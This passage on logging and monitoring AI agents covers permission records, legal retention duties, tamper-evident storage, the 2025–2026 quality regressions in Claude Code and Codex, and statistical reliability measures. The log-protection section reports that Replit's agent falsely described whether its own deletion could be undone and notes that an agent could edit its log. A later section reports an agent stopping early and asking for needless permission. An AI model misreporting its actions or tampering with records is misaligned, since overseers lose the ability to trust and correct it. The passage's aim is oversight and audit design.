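| Later reversal | Refund cancelled two days later as a duplicate | No field | No event |

Operators can keep a full record by adding their own fields to a span, but because the conventions have gaps, two companies' permission records will rarely be comparable.

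Rejected requests are the easiest to leave out of the record. An `execute_tool` span describes a tool that ran, so a refund that a staff member refuses has no such span. The request would appear only in the model's output, and recording that output is opt-in. The default spans therefore don't distinguish an agent that requested ten improper refunds and was refused each time from one that never requested any.

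The record also needs to include both the action the agent proposed and the action that was carried out. A staff member might approve the refund but lower it from $420 to $400. Claude Code allows for such changes, and Anthropic warns that the arguments in the decision event may differ from those in the result event. The two events share an identifier, so an auditor can compare them.

An approver's authority is harder to log than the approval click because it is set before the run starts. If staff member 118 could approve only $400, her approval of $420 was itself a failure, but the log can show this only if it includes her limit on that day or points to the version of the policy then in force. A reversal is hard to log because it may come days after the trace has ended, from a different person in a different system. The airline can link the reversal to the original action by storing the original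 tool call's identifier with the cancellation.

### What Claude Code and Codex export

Claude Code produces a `tool_decision` event whenever a tool call is accepted or rejected. The event's `source` field shows who or what made the decision, using one of six values. "config" means that settings decided automatically, and "hook" means that a program written by the user or their company did. The other four describe the user's response to a permission prompt: a one-time or session-long yes, a yes with a saved rule for the future, a no, or closing the prompt without answering. Anthropic lists the same values for Cowork, another of its agent products.

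The value "config" covers the project's settings, the company's policy, the current permission mode and tools that are always safe, and does not distinguish between these. It also covers cases in which the permission request itself failed. The same human choice can also produce very different counts. If a programmer allows file edits for the rest of a session and the agent then makes 40 more, the interactive version logs one event from the user and 40 from "config", so people appear to have approved about 2% of the edits. When another program runs Claude Code through its development kit, all 41 events count as the user's.

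Software updates can shift the numbers too. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code labelled a failed permission request as a rejection by the user. After the update it labelled the same failure "config". A company that tracked rejections as a sign of bad suggestions might have seen them fall that week with no change in the agent or its users. This is a good reason to log the version of the recording software next to the version of the agent. (How often people approve or interrupt agents, and what that says about reliability, is a separate matter that comes up later.)

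What each event records about the user depends on how that person signed in. If they used a Claude account, every event includes their email address and an account identifier. If they used only an access key, or went through Amazon's or Google's cloud, events identify only the installation and the session, and the company must add the person's identity itself. When several colleagues use Claude in a Slack channel, the agent works under a shared company identity, so the user fields don't identify who asked for the work.

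Documented events can also be missing. A user reported on GitHub that Claude Code 2.1.42 recorded no `tool_decision` events when it ran without an interactive screen. The user rated the impact as low because the event for a tool's result repeats the decision. But that event exists only for tools that ran, so these sessions would have had no record of rejections. Later versions may have fixed the fault.

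OpenAI's command-line coding agent, Codex CLI, exports a similar event called `codex.tool_decision`. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), the event records the tool, the decision and its source. A short query can list every shell command that a user approved in the last day. Vaughan argues that a company can use these events to prove that no command ran in production unless an approval rule matched it or a person approved it.

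To show that no command ran without approval, the company needs a complete list of the commands that ran as well as the approval events. The best check comes from a system outside the agent. Each night, the airline could compare the refunds in its payment system with the approvals in its log. Any refund without an approval would point to a missing record or an unauthorised payment.

### Legal duties to keep logs

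The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A refund agent or coding assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article gives little detail about which events to record, except for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for those systems must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Recording who verified the result is the closest the article comes to requiring a permission record, and this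 requirement doesn't apply to other high-risk systems.

Article 19 requires the provider (the company that supplies the system) to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer (the organisation that uses it). Each is responsible only for the logs under its control, and must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change this period.

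None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," July 2026). They start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Default retention periods may be shorter than six months. Claude Code, for example, deletes session transcripts from the user's machine after 30 days by default. A company that used it as part of a high-risk system would have to extend that period or export the events to a store that keeps them longer.

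The Act doesn't set a format for logs. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have worked on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. In the United States, a report from the standards agency NIST, AI 800-4, covers the monitoring of deployed AI, but it is guidance and doesn't require companies to log anything. So for most agents, the operator, its customers and its auditors decide what to log.

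### Storage and sampling

Full records of long runs get large because each call to the model includes the whole conversation so far. If a run has *n* calls and each adds *m* kilobytes, storing the complete input of every call takes

m × n(n + 1) / 2

kilobytes. With 100 calls that add 1 KB each, the log holds 5,050 KB, although the conversation itself is only 100 KB long. An earlier version of the conventions avoided the repetition by recording each message as its own event. According to Greptime, this flooded long conversations with small events that were painful to search and connect.

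Sampling saves space by keeping only some traces. Vaughan recommends keeping 10% for routine monitoring of a team of 50 engineers. A random tenth is enough to estimate common quantities such as the average cost of a run, though the margin of error is about three times as wide as with all the data. But it often misses rare events. If 10 of the month's refunds went to the wrong customer, a 10% sample has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of including none of them.

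Deciding which runs to keep after they finish works better for finding faults. The airline could keep every run with an error, a rejection or a refund above $300, and a tenth of the rest. It would then have to correct its statistics, because errors would be overrepresented in the stored runs. Suppose 200 of 10,000 runs ended in an error, a rate of 2%. If the airline keeps all 200 and 980 of the other 9,800, the error rate among stored runs is 17%. To recover the 2% rate, it has to count each of the 980 runs ten times.

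Records of permission decisions are small, and an auditor may need any one of them, so it makes sense to exempt them from sampling. Similarly, if a developer has set up a function that sends a span's contents to a separate store, OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend calling it whether or not the span is sampled.

### Privacy and leaked secrets

A full log of the refund agent contains customers' names, travel plans and complaints. A coding agent's log may contain passwords, because people and agents type them into commands. Claude Code's detailed logging records full shell commands, and Anthropic advises companies to turn it on only if the system that collects the events is approved to hold such data. A central log also gathers the secrets of every machine that sends it data.

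Redaction removes or masks sensitive values before storage, but it can miss values in fields it isn't set to check. Since version 2.1.287, Claude Code puts the text of a prompt in two fields, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, because some databases mishandle the field name `prompt`. A company with an older filter that deletes only `prompt` would now store every prompt in full. Filters that search for patterns can also miss sensitive values. A program can recognise a card number by its format, but a booking reference such as "K7Q2" looks like any other short string, even though the reference and a surname are often enough to open a booking.

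Replacing a value with a hash, a fixed-length code computed from it, lets analysts count distinct values without seeing them. But if there are few possible values, an attacker can hash each one and look for a match. Anthropic mentions this risk for its hash of a company's policy settings, which it sends only if the company opts in. A four-character booking reference would be far easier to guess than those settings.

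Access limits protect the data that remains. If contents are kept in a separate store, an engineer investigating slow runs can see the spans, but only a few investigators can open the conversations behind them. The airline can also delete a customer's messages after a month and keep the timings for years. Claude Code also limits who controls the logging. Settings in a shared code repository can't turn on the recording of contents or send those contents to another address, so a malicious repository can't use its settings to steal a company's prompts. It can still switch off a stream of telemetry unless the company has fixed that setting centrally.

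Deletion needs checking. Claude Code removes old transcripts only during a session, so a laptop on which nobody starts the program keeps its data indefinitely. Each clean-up logs an event showing how many files were deleted and how many remain past the retention limit. Anthropic cautions that a zero in the second count doesn't prove that every expired file was deleted, because some failures are counted separately as errors.

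### Protecting the log from changes

An operator that has lost money or a supplier that faces a claim may have a reason to edit the log. The agent could also alter it if it has write access to the log's storage. Replit's agent gave a false account of whether a deletion it had made could be undone, which is a good argument for having the scaffold write the log and send it straight to a system the agent can't reach.

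Vaughan suggests write-once storage, such as Amazon's S3 Object Lock, which blocks changes and deletions for a set period. Another method makes changes detectable instead of impossible. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i),

where e_i is the i-th entry and H is the hash function. If someone later changes the refund in entry 500 from $4,200 to $420, the hash of entry 500 no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. An insider could recompute all of them, so the operator should regularly give the latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor.

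Neither method helps if an event never reached the store or was wrong when recorded, though Vaughan calls write-once storage "tamper-proof". Locked storage also conflicts with privacy, because the airline can't delete a customer's data before the lock expires. The airline can reduce this conflict by locking only the permission record, with an internal customer number instead of a name, and keeping the conversation in ordinary storage, where it can still delete the text.

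## September 2025 to April 2026: unannounced drops in quality and the public trackers

The airline can log every change it makes to its own agent, but not those its model supplier makes without telling anyone. In September 2025 and again in April 2026, Anthropic had to explain why Claude had become worse for some of its users. Both times, users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it.

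### Three server faults in August 2025

Complaints about Claude's answers began in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, staff at first couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August. They found three faults in the systems that run the models:

- From August 5, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. The share was 0.8% at first. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased it, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it reached 16%.
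- From August 25, a wrong setting occasionally made the models produce text that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. Sonnet 4 had this fault until September 2.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing the next token exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed this for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for two other models.

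About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server because of the first fault, far more than the 0.8% figure suggests. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, 30% of users would be affected after sending 45 messages each. In practice the routing was "sticky", so a user who landed on a wrong server was likely to stay there. Some people therefore had a bad session while others saw nothing unusual, and their reports contradicted each other.

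The average success rate would have barely changed. If misrouted coding tasks had succeeded 20 percentage points less often, the overall rate would have fallen by 0.16 points with 0.8% of tasks misrouted, and by only 3.2 points with 16% misrouted.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its own tests missed the faults. The tests were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so those mistakes didn't show up in the final scores. A run that passes after the agent repairs a corrupted line counts the same as a clean run, although its log would contain extra steps. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Nobody immediately connected the jump in complaints on August 29 with that day's traffic change, because the change was routine. The company promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems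 that serve customers.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, that autumn. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found several small causes rather than a single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Quality fell each time the model compacted a long session by replacing the conversation with a summary to free up space. A bug that made answers switch language midway affected under 0.25% of sessions. To find the hardware problem, the team modelled how the share of users who kept using Codex varied with the model, client version, server cluster and hardware, then tested each type of hardware separately.

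The team also tested every version of the Codex client from 0.40 onwards but missed one fault, which first shipped in version 0.43 on October 1. The user johnzfitch reported it, with a way to reproduce it, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* on January 8, 2026.

### MarginLab's daily test

MarginLab, which has no ties to the model companies, built a public tracker in response to the September postmortem, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. The tracker runs the latest release of Claude Code every day on about 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark in which an agent changes the code of a real software project and automated tests check whether the change works. MarginLab chose tasks that the models are unlikely to have seen in training.

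*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that runs Claude Code itself, with no custom scaffold, so it tests the product that users get. The tracker also publishes tokens, cost, running time and tool calls, which can reveal problems that the pass rate doesn't show, such as an agent that still solves the tasks but needs twice as many tool calls.

The tracker computes a pass rate for each day, week and month and compares it with a baseline. In late January 2026, the pass rate over the past month's 655 runs was 54%, against a baseline of 58%, and the tracker marked the fall as statistically significant. This set off a long discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News (copied on frontpage). Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied that the scaffold had had a fault from January 26 until the team removed it on January 28.

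That fault can't easily account for the whole fall. Three days of testing make up about 150 of the 655 runs. The fault alone would have had to lower the pass rate by about 17 points on each of those days to pull the month's average down by 4 points.

### How many runs it takes to detect a small fall

If every run is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the 95% margin of error on a pass rate from *n* runs is approximately

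1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 50 runs at 58%, this gives a margin of ±14 points, so an unchanged agent could easily score 50% one day and 66% the next. For 655 runs at 54%, the margin is ±3.8 points, so a fall of 4 points only just exceeds it.

That calculation treats the 58% baseline as exact. One commenter on frontpage objected that the baseline is also an estimate with its own error, and that the tracker appeared to ignore it. The correct margin is the one for the difference between two rates:

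1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

If the baseline also came from 655 runs, this margin is ±5.4 points, and the 4-point fall is within it. An unchanged agent would show a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 14% of the time. Another commenter asked whether the chart began on a good day, which would make later results look like a decline.

Checking more often produces more false alarms. If each daily check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged agent has a 79% chance of triggering at least one within 30 days. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, therefore adjusts the significance threshold to account for every comparison made, including any the user might prefer not to report.

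A tracker can also miss a real fall. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real change the test's power, and usually aim for 80%. The number of independent runs needed on each side of the comparison is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / δ²,

where δ is the size of the fall and 0.84 is the value for 80% power. For a fall from 58% to 55%, *n* is about 4,300. At 50 runs a day, MarginLab would need 86 days before the change and 86 days after it. The tasks cost $2 to $3 each at list prices in early 2026, so the two sides together would cost somewhere around $17,000 to $26,000. With 655 runs on each side, a real 4-point fall would show up as significant only about 31% of the time.

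### Running the same tasks again

The figure of 4,300 assumes a new task for every run. Pass rates then vary both because some tasks are harder than others and because an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. MarginLab reuses the same tasks, so only the second kind of variation affects the comparison between January and February.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six combinations of model and scaffold ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks, at two temperature settings. One agent succeeded 63.5% of the time on average, and the standard deviation of its ten scores was 1.1 points. With 500 new tasks each time, the standard deviation would have been about 2.2 points. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so reusing the tasks cuts that number to roughly a quarter, from 4,300 per side to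 about 1,100 for the 3-point fall.

The saving in runs was smaller for agents whose results varied more on each task. One agent, which averaged 34.4%, had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 for new tasks, so the number of runs needed fell only by half. These standard deviations are rough because each comes from ten scores. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis from the same work, in which detecting a 2-point gain took about nine runs of all 500 tasks and detecting a 1-point gain took about 36.

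This makes the January fall in MarginLab's results more credible. If the baseline came from 655 runs of the same tasks, and MarginLab's agent was about as steady as these two, the margin on the difference would shrink from ±5.4 points to between ±3 and ±4. A 4-point fall would then be at or slightly beyond the margin. Checking whether the fall was real would require the results for each task, not just the monthly pass rates.

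Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired analysis for comparing two runs on the same tasks, which averages the differences on each task. Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks before and after an update, and its score falls from 58% to 55%. If the runs are treated as separate samples, the margin on that 3-point fall is ±6.1 points. If the records show that 30 tasks went from pass to fail, 15 went from fail to pass, and the other 455 didn't change, the margin on the paired difference is only ±2.6 points, so the fall is statistically significant.

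Reusing tasks is a disadvantage, however, for estimating how often Claude Code succeeds on all tasks of this kind. For that purpose, 655 runs spread over 50 tasks are much weaker evidence than 655 different tasks would be. If differences between tasks make up three quarters of the variation, as for the steadier agent above, the margin on the 54% is about ±12 points rather than ±3.8, and more runs of the same 50 tasks would hardly reduce it. An operator can therefore measure an agent's decline on a set of tasks quite precisely without knowing whether it has also got worse on customers' work.

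Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the noise either. Bjarnason and colleagues found variation between runs even at zero, and one model's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. A test at zero would therefore have measured a different agent from the one in use. Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, suggested on Hacker News that MarginLab use 300 tasks and run them five or ten times a day. That would have dealt with both problems but cost 30 to 60 times as much.

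### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude Code grew again in March 2026. On April 23, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic attributed them to three changes.

| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning discarded after an idle hour, on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
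| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

All three changes were in Claude Code or its settings. The API, which other companies' software uses to call the models, was unaffected, so a test that called the models directly would have shown no problem. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline in quality.

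#### Lower reasoning effort

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and told users in a message inside the program. Most users kept the new default, but many complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change.

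The tests had detected this drop in quality, but the company misjudged how much quality its users would give up for speed. It could have learned this sooner by giving the new default to a random tenth of users and comparing how often they rejected edits, repeated a request or switched back to high effort. This requires logging the effort setting for every run.

It also helps to log how much reasoning the model produced. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) reported there on five transcripts from one user. The telemetry showed high effort on every request, which ruled out the new default as the cause. But the turns in which the model had made things up, such as a version number, contained no reasoning, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Five transcripts are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show how logging only the requested setting could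 mislead an investigator.

Users can find signs of such changes in their own logs. According to Claw Times, Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. The average number of times the agent read code before editing it fell from 6.6 to 2. A script that detected the agent stopping early or asking for unnecessary permission had never fired before March 8, then fired about ten times a day until the end of the month. That timing fits the lower effort setting better than the bug of March 26. Laurenzo had no comparison group, and her team's work might also have changed. Still, anyone who logs tool calls can count reads before edits without knowing the right answer to any task, and this count changed far more than a benchmark score probably would.

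#### Discarded reasoning

Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, so the model can see why it made previous edits. The provider keeps the processed text in a temporary store, or cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cache no longer holds the text, and the model has to process it all again. According to InfoQ (2026), Cherny gave the extreme case of a user returning to a conversation of 900,000 tokens, whose next message would use a large part of their usage limit.

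To reduce this cost, Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug made Claude Code clear it on every later turn as well. The agent kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier actions, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools.

The bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause, partly because its staff had a different setup. One internal experiment affected how messages were queued, and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. A daily benchmark would probably have missed it too, because an agent doesn't stop for an hour partway through a benchmark task.

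A resumed session should miss the cache once and then use it again, but in the affected sessions every request missed. A telemetry chart of cache misses by the number of turns since the break would have shown this without anyone reading a conversation. Anthropic believes these misses also explain why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected, a complaint that had seemed unrelated.

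A simple test would have caught the bug before release. It would start a session, move the clock forward by more than an hour, send three messages and check that the third request still contains the reasoning from the first two. Because this test has a definite right answer, it needs only one run rather than thousands.

Engineers can also build such tests from recorded sessions. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records everything unpredictable in a run, such as the model's responses and the results of tool calls. It can then replay some of these while running new code for the rest. In this case, it could replay the model's old responses while the new version of Claude Code assembled the requests, and engineers could see that the reasoning was missing. In a trial on six recorded failures, the tests always failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. The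 trial was small, however, and the model's responses were simulated. To catch this bug, engineers would also need to have already recorded a session with a long break in it.

#### The length limit

Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot. For its release on April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The line capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

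During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time, a method called ablation, and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit. It could have included ablation in the original testing by running the same tasks with and without the new line and comparing the results task by task.

The postmortem doesn't give the number of runs behind the 3% drop, which could be due to chance if Anthropic looked at many tests. With ten unrelated tests at the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm is 40%. But the drop appeared in both models, which makes chance less likely. Removing one line from a prompt takes little effort, so Anthropic didn't need strong proof before doing it.

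The length limit arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users who switched to the new model couldn't separate the effects of the two. Trackers have the same problem. *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, by Dylan Brown, uses each model's median pass rate over the first 14 days after release as its baseline, so that a new model isn't judged by an old model's standard. The baselines were about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7. Brown sells access to competing models, so he benefits if customers worry about any one of them. The limit covered only the first few of the 14 days for Opus 4.7 and should have had little effect on the median. But if a fault ships with a model and lasts for most of the two weeks, it becomes part of the baseline, and fixing it looks like an improvement.

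### What users' reports contributed

Anthropic credits the fixes to users who sent feedback from inside the program or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. Its own tests and staff hadn't reproduced the problems at first. OpenAI's team also made more progress after it improved its feedback command, which let engineers trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it.

Users also report declines that didn't happen. In the discussion copied on frontpage, a developer of another AI product recalled announcing improvements before they had gone live. Users immediately wrote in to praise the return of the "missing" performance. People also bring harder tasks as their projects grow, and they remember their best results. The number of complaints is therefore poor evidence of how far quality has fallen. A complaint with a session identifier is more useful, because an engineer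 can look up what happened and turn it into a test.

Anthropic said in both postmortems that it doesn't deliberately make its models worse. Many users suspected it of doing so to save computing power, and Fortune (2026) expected the April admission to add to that speculation. The documented faults account for many of the symptoms people described, but an outsider can't confirm from a postmortem that nothing else changed.

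After April, Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, continue to test prompts line by line, and limit changes meant for one model to that model. Changes that might reduce quality would go through a longer trial period and then be released gradually. The company also gave its automated code reviewer access to more of the related code. When it tried the reviewer on the changes that had introduced the idle-session bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug with that extra code available, while Opus 4.6 did not.

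### Versioning the whole system

In his comment on the postmortem, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) stressed that the models themselves did not cause the drop in quality. Opus 4.6 kept the same name after March 4, but Claude Code users had a noticeably different agent. The August faults were in the servers and changed neither the model's name nor the version of Claude Code. A test result is therefore valid only for one combination of model, scaffold, prompt and settings, and operators should version and test that combination.

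For the refund agent, each run's log could carry a short record like this one, with invented values:

```
model             model-a, version of 2026-03-02
scaffold          refund-agent 4.2.1
system prompt     hash 9f3c
tool definitions  hash 71be
settings          effort high, temperature 1.0
experiments       short-greeting: on
served through    supplier's own API, region EU
```

The hashes change whenever anyone edits the text, even if they forget to raise the version number. The airline can group its runs by any line of this record and see whether a drop in quality in March began with a new prompt or a new scaffold. Several changes can arrive on the same day. Anthropic (2026) lists two numbered releases of Claude Code for April 16, in addition to the new model and its prompt.

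Engineers often ship a change behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on for only some users. With *k* independent flags, a product has 2^k possible versions, so ten flags produce 1,024. Nobody can test every combination as the flags accumulate. OpenAI's team removed over 60 flags during its Codex investigation and planned to remove 80 more. Having staff use the public version also helps, because they then use the same combination as customers.

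An operator that depends on someone else's model can check whether a drop in quality came from its own changes. The airline could keep last month's scaffold and prompt and run them alongside the current ones, on the same day and the same refund requests. If only the current version does worse, the cause is probably something the airline changed. If both do worse than last month, the cause is more likely on the supplier's side. MarginLab always tests the latest release, so its pass rate reflects what users are getting today, but it can't by itself separate the effect of a new scaffold from that of a change in the servers.

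## February 2026: twelve measures of reliability

A daily pass rate can show that an agent has got worse, but not whether it fails on the same tasks each time, handles reworded requests or can detect its own likely mistakes. In February 2026 Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University published a preprint with twelve measures of such properties. The final version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, covers newer models and corrects one formula.

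The measures fall into four dimensions, which the group took from industries where failures can kill people. Aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time (consistency). Car and aircraft makers test their products with failed sensors and in extreme temperatures (robustness). Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimate how likely each is (predictability). Aviation also sets its strictest limits for the worst outcomes, with a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (safety). "Safety" here means only how often an agent breaks rules during ordinary work, and how badly.

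All twelve measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Choice of actions | Whether the runs use the same tools in the same proportions |
| | Order of actions | Whether the runs use them in the same sequence |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay similar |
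| Robustness | Faults | How much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much it keeps when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Wording | How much it keeps when users phrase the task differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How well stated confidence separates successes from failures |
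| | Brier score | Both of these in one number |
| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent finishes without breaking a rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen |

The group admits that its choice of measures is partly subjective. In *New Paper*, their blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they settled on the list before running any experiments so that the results could not influence it.

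### How the group ran the tests

The final paper covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that came out between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model worked through two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each:

- GAIA has 165 questions that require a general assistant to search the web, read files or run code. A program checks the answer against the correct one.
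- τ-bench's airline tasks are the simulated customer-service conversations from 2024. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50, so the group used the remaining 26.

Those errors affected predictability as well as accuracy, because an agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. On Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an accuracy of 52.8% and a predictability of 0.56 on the original tasks, and 71.8% and 0.78 on the clean ones.

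According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times at temperature zero, where the model allowed that setting. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with faults in 20% of tool calls, and with changed data formats, such as "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00". After each run, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o reworded the instructions and checked the logs for broken rules.

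Some of the published scores don't fit five runs per task. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5%. Five runs of each of the 26 tasks would produce 130 results, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%. With three runs per task, 62 successes out of 78 does, so GPT-5.5 most likely ran each task only three times. The 60.3% in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* also fits three runs (47 out of 78) but not five.

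### Consistency

Outcome consistency uses p̂, the share of a task's runs that succeeded:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)².

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. Four successes in five runs give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The group's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Princeton University, 2026), sent to the US standards agency NIST, describes an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts. That agent would score 0.04.

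The formula uses only whether each run succeeded or failed. If the correct refund is $420 and the agent offers $400 in one run and $150 in the next, both runs are failures, so the agent counts as perfectly consistent.

Two of the measures compare which actions an agent takes across runs and in what order. Suppose the refund agent looks up the booking, reads the policy and pays in one run, but reads the policy first in the next. Both runs use the same three tools equally often, so the choice of actions scores 1. The score for order is found by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer one, and subtracting the result from 1. Here, two replacements in a sequence of three give 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The airline could compute both scores from the tool spans in its traces, although this difference wouldn't matter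 to an auditor, who mainly wants to see that the agent read the policy before paying.

The paper scores the choice of actions as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of proportions are. Princeton University's *Methodology* web page subtracts the square root of the divergence instead. A divergence of 0.04 gives a score of 0.96 by the paper's formula and 0.80 by the web page's, so anyone who reuses the measure should state which version they chose.

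Resource consistency is exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over cost, time and other resources. Counting only cost, if processing a refund costs 10 cents on average with a standard deviation of 5 cents, v is 0.5 and the score is 0.61. The paper describes an agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which would make its costs impossible to budget.

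Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages each agent's scores over the two benchmarks. Consistency of outcomes ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, of the choice of actions from 0.77 to 0.90, of their order from 0.58 to 0.78 and of resource use from 0.68 to 0.81. The group sees a "what but not when" pattern, in which agents reliably pick similar actions but vary the order. Part of this gap results from the paper's formula, under which the score for order can never exceed the score for choice, because any difference in which actions an agent takes also changes the sequence.

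GPT-5.5 has a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. GAIA's open-web tasks can be done in more ways than τ-bench's, where an airline's tools and policy limit the options. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, which the Princeton group attributes to larger models having more ways to approach a task.

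### The error in the preprint's formula

The preprint used a different formula for outcome consistency. For each task it was

1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂)),

where s² is the sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of runs. For four successes in five runs, s² is 0.2 and p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.16, so the result is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. The software replaced negative results with zero. Every task with mixed outcomes gave a negative result, whether the agent succeeded in one run of five or four. The measure had become the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. An older page, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, still shows a score of 0.538, which is 14 tasks out of 26.

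Four readers, Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado, independently reported the mistake. Princeton University describes the fix as replacing the sample variance with the variance of the observed runs, which divides by the full number of runs. That change alone would not have worked. For outcomes that are only 0 or 1, the variance of the observed runs is exactly p̂(1 − p̂), so the ratio would be 1 and every mixed task would still score zero. The final formula works because it also has a new denominator, 0.25, the largest variance that any success rate allows:

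1 − p̂(1 − p̂) / 0.25 = (2p̂ − 1)².

The preprint understated agents' consistency. Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% in the blog post and 0.55 to 0.87 in the final results, though the models and the scaffold also changed in between.

Even the corrected score flatters an agent if there are few runs. If the true chance of success is p and there are K runs, the expected score is

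(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p) / K.

The first term is the score after infinitely many runs. It is 0.36 for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, but the average score is 0.49 with five runs and 0.57 with three. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 but averages 0.20 with five runs, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure and sometimes all have the same result.

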